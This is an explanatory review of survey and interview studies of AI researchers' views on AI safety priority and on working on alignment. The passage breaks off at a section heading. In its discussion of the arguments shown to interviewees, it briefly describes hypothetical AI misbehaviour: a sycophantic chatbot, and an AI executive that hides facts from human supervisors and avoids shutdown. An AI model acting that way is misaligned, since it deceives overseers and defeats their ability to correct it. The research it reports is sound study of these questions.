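# Why machine learning researchers do or do not work on AI safety: the interview and survey evidence

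## What is being asked, and which studies can answer it?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which algorithms derive a system's rules from examples, instead of programmers writing them by hand. Machine learning researchers design these algorithms, test them on data and publish the results. Some prove theorems, but many more spend their time training models, comparing them on standard tests and investigating why one did better than another. A small part of the field works mainly on reducing the risks of AI systems. Since 2016, several teams have surveyed or interviewed AI researchers about those risks, and a few have asked researchers directly why they do or do not work on reducing them.

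Machine learning researchers send their best work to a few yearly conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rather than to journals as in most sciences. Anonymous reviewers accept a fraction of the submissions. A doctoral student usually needs several such papers to get a good research job, and has perhaps five years to write them. The supervisor has a large say in the topic, partly because they know what reviewers like and partly because the student's salary often comes from the supervisor's grant for a particular line of work. A student who wants to change subject has to find someone able to supervise the new one, money to live on, and reviewers who will recognise the result as a contribution. Senior people have more freedom, but a new assistant professor still has to publish and win grants before the university decides whether to offer a permanent post, and a company researcher's manager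 has a say in what they work on.

The same system determines whom the surveys reach, because most of them take their invitation lists from published papers. Their samples therefore include people who have already had some success, but leave out those who gave up and those who left for a safety organisation and stopped publishing in the usual places.

### Safety and alignment

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research, and the studies define it differently. The best-known definition comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined AI safety research as any AI-related work that aims mainly at "minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making the systems more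 capable. The examples shown to respondents, listed in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), include making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), measuring bias in models, studying long-term threats to humanity's existence, and policy research on how to spread AI's benefits.

A researcher might stick bits of tape on road signs to find out when a car's vision system misreads them, then look for a way to make the system slow the car down when it is unsure. This counts as safety research because of its purpose. Nearly the same experiment would fall outside the definition if it were run to rank higher on an image recognition leaderboard.

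AI alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval. Because agreement earns approval, the chatbot ends up telling people they are right when they are wrong, which the company did not want. A researcher who looks for a training method that favours true answers, even unwelcome ones, is working on alignment.

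Two more labels come from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Near-term safety meant work on the privacy, fairness and robustness of today's systems, where a robust system is one that keeps working in conditions that were absent from its training. Long-term safety meant alignment and other work aimed at much more advanced systems. The road-sign researcher's work is clearly near-term. The chatbot researcher's work is harder to classify. The fault exists now, but many people study it because they expect it to get worse as systems grow more capable. When Gates asked about long-term work, some interviewees also said yes but meant fairness or robustness, so the analysts had to keep a separate category for that answer.

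### Four questions

"Do AI researchers care about safety?" can mean at least four things, and people who quote the surveys often run them together.

The priority question, as ESPAI asks it, is how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". Respondents can answer "more" without committing any of their own time or money, since the question is about what other people should spend.

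The argument question is whether the respondent accepts the case for doing the research, which is usually about very advanced systems. ESPAI respondents read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a machine's objective may fail to match human values, and that a capable machine will try to keep itself running and gather resources because both help it finish its task. AI Impacts then asked whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is. Somebody may think the problem is serious and still think that nobody can do much about it yet. Gates presented similar ideas to interviewees using the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, which might do things its designers never intended, and might avoid being shut down because a shutdown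 would prevent it from carrying out its plans.

Another question, about willingness, is whether respondents would work on AI safety themselves, which requires them to think about their time, skills and jobs. Those who say no normally give a reason, but it may differ from what caused the refusal.

The conduct question is whether the respondent has done any AI safety work. Researchers can ask this in a questionnaire, but papers, grants and job moves would be better evidence. Conduct is also easy to confuse with willingness. In one prompt, Gates asked interviewees whether they had taken, or would take, any action in their work to address the risks they saw, so a "yes" could refer to last year's paper or a vague intention. Gates wrote to interviewees again five to six months later and asked whether the conversation had led them to do anything new at work, which is closer to a measure of conduct.

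Marta, a hypothetical third-year doctoral student, works on computer vision. Her salary comes from her supervisor's grant for spotting crop disease in drone photographs. She has one conference paper and wants three before she graduates. In a survey, she ticks "more" for safety research because not much of it seems to go on. She reads Russell's passage and finds it convincing. She would not work on the problem, because nobody in her department could supervise it and she would not know how to start. She has never worked on it either. Her four answers are honest and consistent, but a journalist who saw only the first two could present her as an alarmed insider, and one who saw only the last two could present her as indifferent.

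Marta's office mate, by contrast, thinks that talk of runaway machines is silly and that society already spends enough on safety, but he has published two papers on making image classifiers harder to fool. He has probably done safety research by ESPAI's definition, but he has not by the interviewers' long-term label.

### How the studies collect answers

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it, but survey teams calculate it differently. In summer 2024 a group at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods gives 4% for the same survey. Both figures fit the data, since people started 7,595 questionnaires (7.6% of invitations) and the team analysed 4,260 (4.3%). For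 its own 2023 survey, the ESPAI, AI Impacts reports 15%, counting everyone who answered at least one question, out of 18,459 working email addresses. Counting everyone who opened the questionnaire would raise that to nearly 18%. The ESPAI's response rate is higher by either count, though the gap is smaller than comparing 15% with 4% suggests. The ESPAI also paid respondents $50, while the London team paid nothing.

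A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. For example, if worried researchers are more likely to fill in a survey about AI, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are. Keeping the invitation vague about the subject can reduce this bias. ESPAI's 2023 invitation referred to "the future of AI progress", and Gates's emails did not mention AI safety. Vague invitations don't remove every kind of selection, however. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5% among conference authors, and thought it had skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work, or wanted the money.

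A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. The standard check is to randomly assign people different wordings and compare their answers. In 2023, half of the ESPAI respondents saw a list of safety research that included work on bias and half saw the list without it, so a difference in their answers would suggest an effect of the list rather than a difference between the groups. ESPAI also assigns whole questions at random to keep the survey short, so only 1,329 of the 2,778 participants in 2023 answered the priority question, and most of the others never saw it.

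A semi-structured interview follows a list of questions but lets the interviewer skip, add or reword them. Gates used the term in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* for the first eleven published conversations, which ran for 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. An interviewer can ask "why?" more than once, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow. The drawback is that different people get different questions. The project's overview page, *Interviews*, has answers on willingness to work on AI safety from only 55 of the 97 interviewees.

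To turn interview transcripts into numbers, an analyst tags each passage with a short label, such as "not my problem", and counts the labels. The London team did the same with written answers about what worried respondents most about AI. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for all 3,718 answers, with up to three per answer. Other analysts could have chosen different categories, so a percentage based on tags depends on the analysts' judgement in a way that a percentage of ticked boxes does not.

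### The main studies

The ESPAI surveys provide quantitative evidence, while the 2022 interviews record researchers' reasons. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* extends the survey series to 2024. Most of the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so the answers can be compared over time, although invitations went to authors at two conferences through 2022 and at six venues from 2023. For the interviews, Gates drew 92 people at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and added five on recommendation.

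Three other surveys are relevant to the argument question, but none of them presented researchers with an argument, so the table marks them as "indirect". Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors in 2019 how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists in 2022 whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Grace and colleagues describe both of these surveys. The London survey, which the team first published as *Visions, values, voices* (2025), is relevant because it asked researchers about their worries.

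*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two small surveys of people interested in safety work. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers into the field, ran one in early 2021. It asked people what information they lacked, what would help them, and why they might not work on AI safety. The other came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and asked people what they would do next. AI Safety Support spread its survey as widely as it could, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and one of the people behind it guessed that half the answers came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Both surveys are useful for finding out what stops people who are already interested, but neither can show what a typical machine learning researcher thinks.

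| Study | Year held | Respondents | Number who answered | Questions addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | 352 (167 on priority) | Priority, argument |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | Priority; argument (indirect) |
| AI Safety Support | 2021 | People interested in AI safety | No overall total; 120 from industry and academia on one question | Willingness |
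| 2022 interviews | 2022 | Mostly authors of NeurIPS and ICML submissions | 97 (55 on willingness) | Argument, willingness, some conduct |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 (263 on priority) | Priority, argument |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | Argument (indirect) |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Not stated | People around an introductory course | 61 | Willingness |
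| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 (1,329 on priority) | Priority, argument |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted online | 4,260 analysed | Argument (indirect) |
| ESPAI | 2024 | Authors at leading venues | 1,580 | Priority, argument |

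## Do AI researchers think safety deserves more priority?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think safety research deserves more priority. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents who were asked about priority wanted society to give AI safety research more of it, and 8% wanted less. How well these figures represent the whole field depends on what respondents took "safety research" to mean and on the views of the much larger number of people who didn't reply.

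### How AI Impacts runs the survey

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 (92%) of them and wrote to each one individually. It did not select eminent people or let the survey spread from colleague to colleague. A questionnaire about AI risk that spreads by word of mouth will mostly reach friends of people who already worry about it.

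Before the main mailing, the team tested whether payment affected the response rate. It put the addresses in random order, offered payment to the first 1,003 people and offered nothing to the next 1,003. After comparing the two response rates, it decided to pay everybody $50, with a choice of a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Payment gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey that would otherwise appeal most to people who like the subject. The team also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders.

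The invitation was vague about the topic, but it listed the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more. Some also recognised the organisers' names.

At some points in the questionnaire, the software randomly chose which of several questions to show each respondent, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because the assignment was random, the 1,329 people who answered the priority question should resemble the other respondents. The smaller sample makes the result somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

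### What the question covers

The ESPAI counts work as safety research only if it reduces risk beyond what more capable systems would achieve anyway. For example, training a bigger model might make a hospital's translation software safer because it makes fewer mistakes, such as giving a patient the wrong dose, but that would still be capabilities research. Research on how to make the software flag sentences it has probably translated wrongly would count as safety research.

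In 2023, Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to those that came with the definition, and showed it to only half of the people who got the question. The new example made no difference to the answers, even though it might have appealed to researchers who care about discrimination in hiring software but have no patience with talk of extinction. Grace and colleagues therefore combined the two halves.

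This is reassuring only about the bias example. Both halves of the sample saw lists that mixed engineering that is useful today with research on threats to humanity's existence. A respondent who ticked "more" might have been thinking of proofs that a medical device's software does what it should, or of a superintelligent machine that won't switch off. So the 70% does not measure the share of researchers who want more work on alignment, which was only one part of what they were judging.

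Answers elsewhere in the 2023 survey suggest that many respondents had nearer-term problems in mind. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals, the scenario closest to what alignment researchers work on, ranked seventh by the share of people choosing "extreme concern". Still, each of the eleven scenarios was a substantial or extreme concern to more than 30% of respondents.

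### From 49% to 70%

In 2023, 36% of respondents said safety should have "more" priority and 34% said "much more". Another 22% thought the current priority was about right, 6% said "less" and 2% said "much less". Among those who wanted a change, nearly nine in ten wanted safety to have more priority.

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2022 wanted safety to have more priority. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts' early summary of the results, gives 69%. With 263 answers, one percentage point is fewer than three people, so the difference is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues also found 68% in favour when they asked in 2019.

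| Survey | Number of people | Wanted more priority | Margin of sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 167 | 49% | ±8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 68% | ±4 points |
| ESPAI 2022 | 263 | 68% | ±6 points |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | ±2 points |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes with the standard formula. It covers only sampling error, which comes from hearing from one random group of people rather than another, and not non-response bias. The rise of 19 points between 2016 and 2022 has a margin of about 9 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rise of 2 points between 2022 and 2023 has a margin of about 6 and could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain that year's figure, because respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those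 from the original two.

Oddly, the share hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, though much else changed. After the 2022 round closed in early August and before the next one, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, large numbers of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. AI Impacts also asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for an even chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year.

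The wording of the question may explain this. Respondents compare the priority they want safety research to have with the priority they think it has now, which changes over time. If a researcher wanted twice as much safety research in 2022 and the amount had doubled by 2023, she would have switched her answer from "more" to "about the same" without changing her mind. If safety was getting more attention in 2023, as the letters and hearings suggest, then a steady 70% means that respondents' idea of the right amount rose too. Likewise, to the extent that safety research grew after 2016, the rise from 49% understates how far opinion moved.

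Because the baseline moves, the 2023 figure is also a poor guide to opinion at the end of 2026. Both AI and the effort to make it safe have changed a great deal in those three years. AI Impacts has since run the 2024 round, but the page announcing it, headlined "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", gives no percentage for the priority question, so the comparison here stops at 2023.

Taken at face value, the 2019 result would put most of the rise before 2020, well before chatbots brought AI safety into the newspapers. But in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the ESPAI team wrote that some of the 2019 answers might not be comparable with the team's own, because only the ESPAI had repeated the old questions to a mostly new group. The commenter made an exception for the part of the 2019 survey in which Zhang's team went back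 to people who had answered in 2016. A change in that group's results can't come from a change in who was asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on those repeat interviews and on 296 researchers in the main sample, but it covers when people expect AI to reach various milestones and does not settle when support for safety research grew.

The 2019 respondents also gave a lower median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction: 2%, against 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI. The two questions were similar but not identical, so wording may explain part of the gap. Still, a group with a median estimate of 2% supported safety research as widely as one with a median of 5%. It seems that people can want more safety research without thinking disaster is likely.

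### More safety research does not mean slower AI

The 2023 answers show that support for safety research and support for slowing down are different opinions, though news reports often treat them as the same. AI Impacts asked 675 respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people wanted to speed up than to slow down, although seven in ten respondents to the survey wanted more priority for safety. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which should have removed the usual objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would carry on.

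*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. This result is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, because the ESPAI respondents had no option to stop and were thinking about AI progress in general. Opinion may well have swung towards a slowdown, given what has happened in between, but a difference in the options or in the people asked could produce a gap of this size without anyone changing their mind.

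More support among researchers for slowing down AI would not necessarily mean more support for safety research. Someone might want a pause because they no longer expect safety research to produce anything in time, while a person who wants companies to go faster might want much more safety research to make that possible.

### Would the people who didn't reply have agreed?

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded to its survey. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the 70% figure would overstate how many researchers think safety deserves more priority.

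People can also decline a survey because they dislike it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Whether or not that criticism is fair, he is an example of what the objection describes, a sceptic whose opinion is missing from the results because it led him to decline.

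In a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the ESPAI team wrote that there were no data on selection bias and that they could not think of a good way to measure it. Someone who had worked on the 2019 survey replied that one could look up a few facts about the people who hadn't answered and see which groups were missing, as Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler had done. AI Impacts did a similar check in 2023. Compared with the average person on the survey's list, women were 66% as likely to take part, people with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely.

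Grace drew on these figures in October 2025, when she published the *FAQ* to answer critics of the survey. Women expected less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, so their absence distorted the results, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction, so representing them fully would have made the sample look slightly more worried. Senior respondents were slightly less worried. According to AI Impacts, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least twenty years in their current field.

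A check like this catches only what one can look up. Two researchers may have the same gender, country and citation count, and differ only in that one of them lies awake thinking about runaway machines. Grace therefore offered some other evidence in the AI Impacts *FAQ*:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Sceptics did not start the survey, see what it was about and storm off in large numbers.
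- When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% said that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Nearly all safety specialists would presumably give that answer, so they can't have been more than about a tenth of the sample.
- The respondents who had thought about it only a little or very little gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample, namely 5%.

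Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part in the survey. A few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But she says there are too few safety researchers to affect the results much.

Her evidence is good support for the estimate of extinction risk, which she was defending, but it applies only partly to the question about priority. The 95% completion rate is relevant to both, but it covers only people who had started the survey, and most nonrespondents never opened it. The comparison with respondents who had given the subject little thought is the strongest of the three, because they had no obvious reason to take part other than the $50. But it compares estimates of extinction risk, and someone could share the 5% estimate and still think that safety research gets enough attention.

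Even if all of the 10.3% who were enthusiasts wanted more priority for safety research, excluding them would leave about 67% of the remaining respondents wanting more. The result among respondents therefore does not depend on the enthusiasts, but this calculation does not cover people who did not respond.

### How wrong could the 70% be?

A short calculation shows what the survey can establish with no assumptions about the missing people. Respondents were 15% of those reached, and 70% of them wanted more priority. Write *q* for the share of non-respondents who would have said the same. The share among everyone reached is then

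0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × *q* = 10.5% + 0.85 × *q*.

The true share would be 10.5% if no non-respondents agreed and 95.5% if they all did. The survey cannot narrow this range without a further assumption. A bigger mailing list would not help, because the width of the range depends on the proportion who reply. The 2019 survey had a slightly higher response rate, about 20% (524 of 2,652 people), but its range is almost as wide.

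A majority of the field would want more priority for safety research as long as *q*, the share of non-respondents who want this, is above about 46.5%. Non-respondents could therefore be 23 points less favourable than respondents, and the majority would remain.

A larger gap than that is possible, but it would require many people like Dietterich. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, a figure she thinks is too high. If it is right, and if none of these people wanted more priority for safety and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the overall share would fall from 70% to 64%. For it to fall to 50% on the same assumptions, about a third of all non-respondents, or more than 5,000 people, would have to be opponents who declined because of their views.

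So many people probably could not have known what they were avoiding. Grace reports that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which is roughly 500 people. The others would have had to guess from the vague invitation or the organisers' names that they would object to the survey. Some no doubt did. Bias could also arise without anyone objecting, if people who find the subject dull are both less likely to open the email and less likely to want more safety research. The payment should have reduced that effect, but nobody knows by how much.

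A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The low rate is therefore not a sign that the team was careless, but a survey with a normal response rate can still miss a particular kind of person. A majority of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 probably did want safety research to have more priority, though the true figure could easily be 60% rather than 70%.

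### Whose priority?

Respondents did not have to say what should get less money or attention in exchange, or whether the extra safety research should come out of their own field's budget. The large majority in favor therefore does not show that they would accept less funding for their own work.

Respondents also did not have to say who should do the work. A specialist in speech recognition may want more safety research but expect people who know about safety to do it. Such division of labour is normal in science, but if most of the 70% reason this way, almost everyone in the field could agree that safety research is needed while very few people do it. After reading Russell's argument, most ESPAI respondents called the problem at least very important, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Finding out whether they would work on it themselves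 required asking them about their own work.

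## What did researchers say in 2022 when asked whether they would work on alignment?

Gates asked AI researchers this question in early 2022, and most of those who answered said no. Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023) counts 35 of the 97 interviewees as saying no, 13 as interested in alignment research under certain conditions and 3 as already doing it. There was no usable answer for the other 46, mostly because Gates never asked them. Disbelief in the danger can hardly be the only reason for the refusals, since 25 of the 35 who said no had agreed at some point in the conversation that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous.

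### Who took part

Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees through papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. The cold emails offered payment and described a study of what productive, active AI researchers think about AI and its future. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men and 57 worked in the United States. Sixty-six were at universities, 21 were at companies, and 7 split their time between the two. Their median age, estimated from graduation dates, was 30. Doctoral students were by far the largest group, at 38, and only 3 interviewees were full professors. Since most interviewees were early in their careers, senior scientists might have given different reasons for saying no.

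The 97 interviews came from two projects. In the first, eleven people agreed beforehand that Gates could publish their transcripts without their names. Six came from the conference lists, and Gates picked the other five as people whose opinions on safety would be particularly useful. The remaining 86 took part in an academic study supervised by an ethics board. Most of them later agreed to share their transcripts, bringing the number of shared transcripts to 83. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that the five hand-picked people had thought about alignment far more than usual. Most people from the conference lists had not heard of it, and had not thought much about the world fifty years ahead. Reading only the first eleven transcripts would therefore make the field seem more familiar with alignment than it was.

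Gates worked at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Its notice for a talk on the first 70 or so interviews, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, describes the project as an attempt to learn how AI researchers see the benefits and risks of their work. But Gates also wanted to persuade people. The notes published with the first transcripts advise others who hope to interest researchers in safety. They compare the interviewer's job to a therapist's, because in both cases the relationship affects how open the other person is to changing their mind. Gates thought that being friendly, knowing the arguments well and having a Stanford post had all helped.

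This probably made interviewees more agreeable than a questionnaire would have. The invitation concealed the subject, but by the time Gates asked whether they would work on alignment, interviewees had usually spent half an hour with a likeable person who was making the case for concern. Any such effect should have inflated the number who said they were interested, which makes the number who declined more striking.

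### How the conversations became numbers

Gates first asked interviewees about their own research, then about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in fifty years or more. Gates then spoke briefly about progress since 2012, using GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as the example, and asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs people do now, including a chief executive's or a scientist's, and if so when. Next, Gates presented the two arguments about risk. Towards the end, Gates asked whether interviewees had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and whether they would work on alignment. Gates also asked some of them what they wished their colleagues believed.

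One of Gates's colleagues then did most of the tagging. Gates helped and occasionally corrected a tag, but did not check them all. The analysts, Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, call the process somewhat haphazard and have invited others to redo it. The taggers could see the rest of the transcript, so someone who had just read an interviewee's scornful reply about machines resisting shutdown would already have an impression of that person when they reached a vague answer about working on alignment. The usual safeguard is to have two people tag the same transcripts separately and see how often they agree.

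The analysts assigned each person's research field twice, once from the interview and once from the person's website and Google Scholar page, and the two sets of labels did not match closely. A person's field ought to be easier to establish than their opinion of an argument about future machines, so the tags for opinions may be at least as imprecise. They can support a finding that about two-thirds of a group said no, but not much that depends on three or four people.

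### Had they heard of it?

*Interviews* reports that 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to know the term "AI safety". Reinforcement learning researchers, whose systems learn by trial and error from rewards, were more likely than others to know both terms. They may have encountered the alignment problem at work, since these systems often collect rewards in ways their designers did not want.

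Researchers can know the idea of alignment without knowing the word. In Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the interviewee, a computational neuroscientist identified only by that code, had heard of AI safety but not of alignment. Asked what AI safety meant, the neuroscientist described methods for making sure that an AI system does what it is supposed to do, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. The 41% is therefore a better guide to how widely the term was known than to how many people had thought about the problem.

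### The two arguments

The example in both arguments was the AI chief executive, whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The alignment argument is that nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the machine will pursue something slightly different from what its owner meant, and the more capable it is, the more that difference matters.

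The other argument concerns what researchers call instrumental incentives, which are reasons to pursue one thing because it helps achieve another. Suppose people must approve an AI's big plans and ask for a one-page memo on each. The AI has far more information than fits on a page, so it has to choose what to include. It learns that when the memo contains certain facts, people shut it down and the plan fails, so it leaves those facts out, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

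Interviewees were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) accepted it at some point. For the shutdown argument, 55 of 91 (60%) did. These figures depend on the analysts' decision to count anyone who called an argument valid even once as accepting it. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. If the analysts had instead counted everyone who ever rejected an argument as rejecting it, acceptance would have been at most 39% (37 of 95) for the alignment argument and at most 44% for the shutdown argument.

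The 18 were not necessarily confused. A person who hears an argument for the first time may well agree, then think of an objection and partly withdraw their agreement. A survey would have recorded whichever answer they had reached when they ticked the box. But their mixed answers make "most researchers accepted the argument" and "most researchers rejected the argument" both defensible descriptions of the same interviews.

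The objections to the alignment argument included these:

- Developers will solve the problem in the ordinary course of making AI work. The analysts warn that this tag covers a very mixed set of answers.
- People will test AI systems before releasing them, catch the faults and add safeguards.
- Designers will not choose an objective that leads to dangerous behaviour.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so a misaligned machine need be no worse than a misaligned person.
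- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

People who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that nobody would design the system's objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise it.

Several of these objections rest on the assumption that somebody will do the work. Safety researchers try to test for dangerous faults, design safe objectives and build supervision that a clever machine can't get around. Interviewees who expected this to happen anyway didn't dispute that it was needed, but thought normal engineering, a company or a government would take care of it. The analysts noticed this belief in many of the interviews. It gives people a reason not to work on alignment themselves, even if they take the danger seriously.

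Human supervision is a weak answer to Gates's example, because the AI in it already has human supervisors and deceives them by choosing what to tell them. Supervision would help only if the supervisors had another way to find out what was happening. Interviewees who proposed having other AI systems do the checking had a better answer, as long as those systems could be trusted. The comparison with humans has a different weakness. A dishonest executive does limited damage partly because other people about as clever can notice, sue or resign, but people might not be as clever as the machines the argument is about.

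Some interviewees accepted that there was a danger but ranked it below others. Seventeen thought that people misusing AI was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals, and eleven thought that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The neuroscientist, who held both opinions to some degree, worried first about AI being used for government surveillance and military targeting, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

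Researchers who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index than those who rejected them (a researcher with an h-index of 8 has eight papers cited at least eight times each). People at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Gates and Shermohammed compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the patterns they found will be due to chance. Still, these results give no sign that the researchers who accepted the arguments were less experienced.

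The differences between fields were large but came from small groups. Eleven of the 19 computer vision researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 3 of the 17 people in near-term safety and related areas. Gates distrusted most of the comparison by field, finding it more chaotic than any other part of the data.

### "Would you work on this?"

Gates varied the wording of the question about willingness. Some people were asked, "What would motivate you to work on this?" Others had to imagine that they were working on alignment a year later and explain how that had come about, or say what would need to be in place for them or their colleagues to take it up. Another prompt was about actions people had taken or would take. The question about motivation is hard to answer without naming a condition, whereas people asked what they have done can answer "nothing". Whether someone's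 answer came out as "interested, but" or "no" therefore depended partly on which version they were asked.

The "no" category also mixes different answers. It holds 35 people, but only 30 explicitly said no. At least five of the 35 said yes but meant near-term safety, which the analysts counted as a no. These people were willing to work on some kind of safety, and by the definition in the ESPAI surveys they may well have been doing so already.

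Many of those who declined said that the problem was not theirs to solve. The analysts counted other research priorities, other interests, the wrong skills and the wrong job as forms of this answer. The neuroscientist, who had said "I completely agree" to the alignment argument, gave the first two reasons. When Gates asked what would cause them to work on preventing long-term risks, they said that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty" to stand up to such problems, but then said, "I have my own interests and priorities." They called long-term risk "something to get to eventually".

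Separating the answers under this heading would have been useful, because they call for different responses. A course might help someone who lacks the skills, and a new job might help someone whose current one doesn't allow for alignment work, but neither would do much for someone who would rather study the brain.

Other people felt they were too far from the forefront of the relevant research to be a good fit. The neuroscientist gave a similar reason in the same conversation. They did not think their field was "really contributing to this problem", and said they would be more concerned if their work were making it worse. Gates agreed that computational neuroscience was unlikely to contribute much and pointed to the companies trying to build advanced AI.

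That exchange raises two ideas, responsibility and competence. A person who has not helped cause a problem may feel less obliged to fix it, and the people building the most capable systems are likely to understand them best. Either idea would excuse most of the field from working on alignment, because few authors at a conference as large as NeurIPS work on the most capable systems. Those who do have employers who want the systems finished.

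Another group wanted to see the problem in existing systems before working on it. This is reasonable for someone trained in an experimental field, because without an example they can't measure the problem or tell whether a proposed solution works. The neuroscientist also wanted evidence, but about timing. They would need to be convinced that the field was heading for an existential risk within the next few years, or to see "huge evidence of the near advent" of generally intelligent systems. They gave this answer in March 2022, and their reason would no longer apply if such evidence appeared.

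Gates's replies in this interview may also have made it easier for the neuroscientist to decline. Gates said that the danger would probably not arrive for a while, mentioning an estimate of around 2060, and added that they did not do technical safety work either: "we all do the things that we want to do." This was kind and probably kept the conversation pleasant, but a more demanding interviewer might have found out whether the neuroscientist would change priorities when challenged.

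### What the interested people wanted

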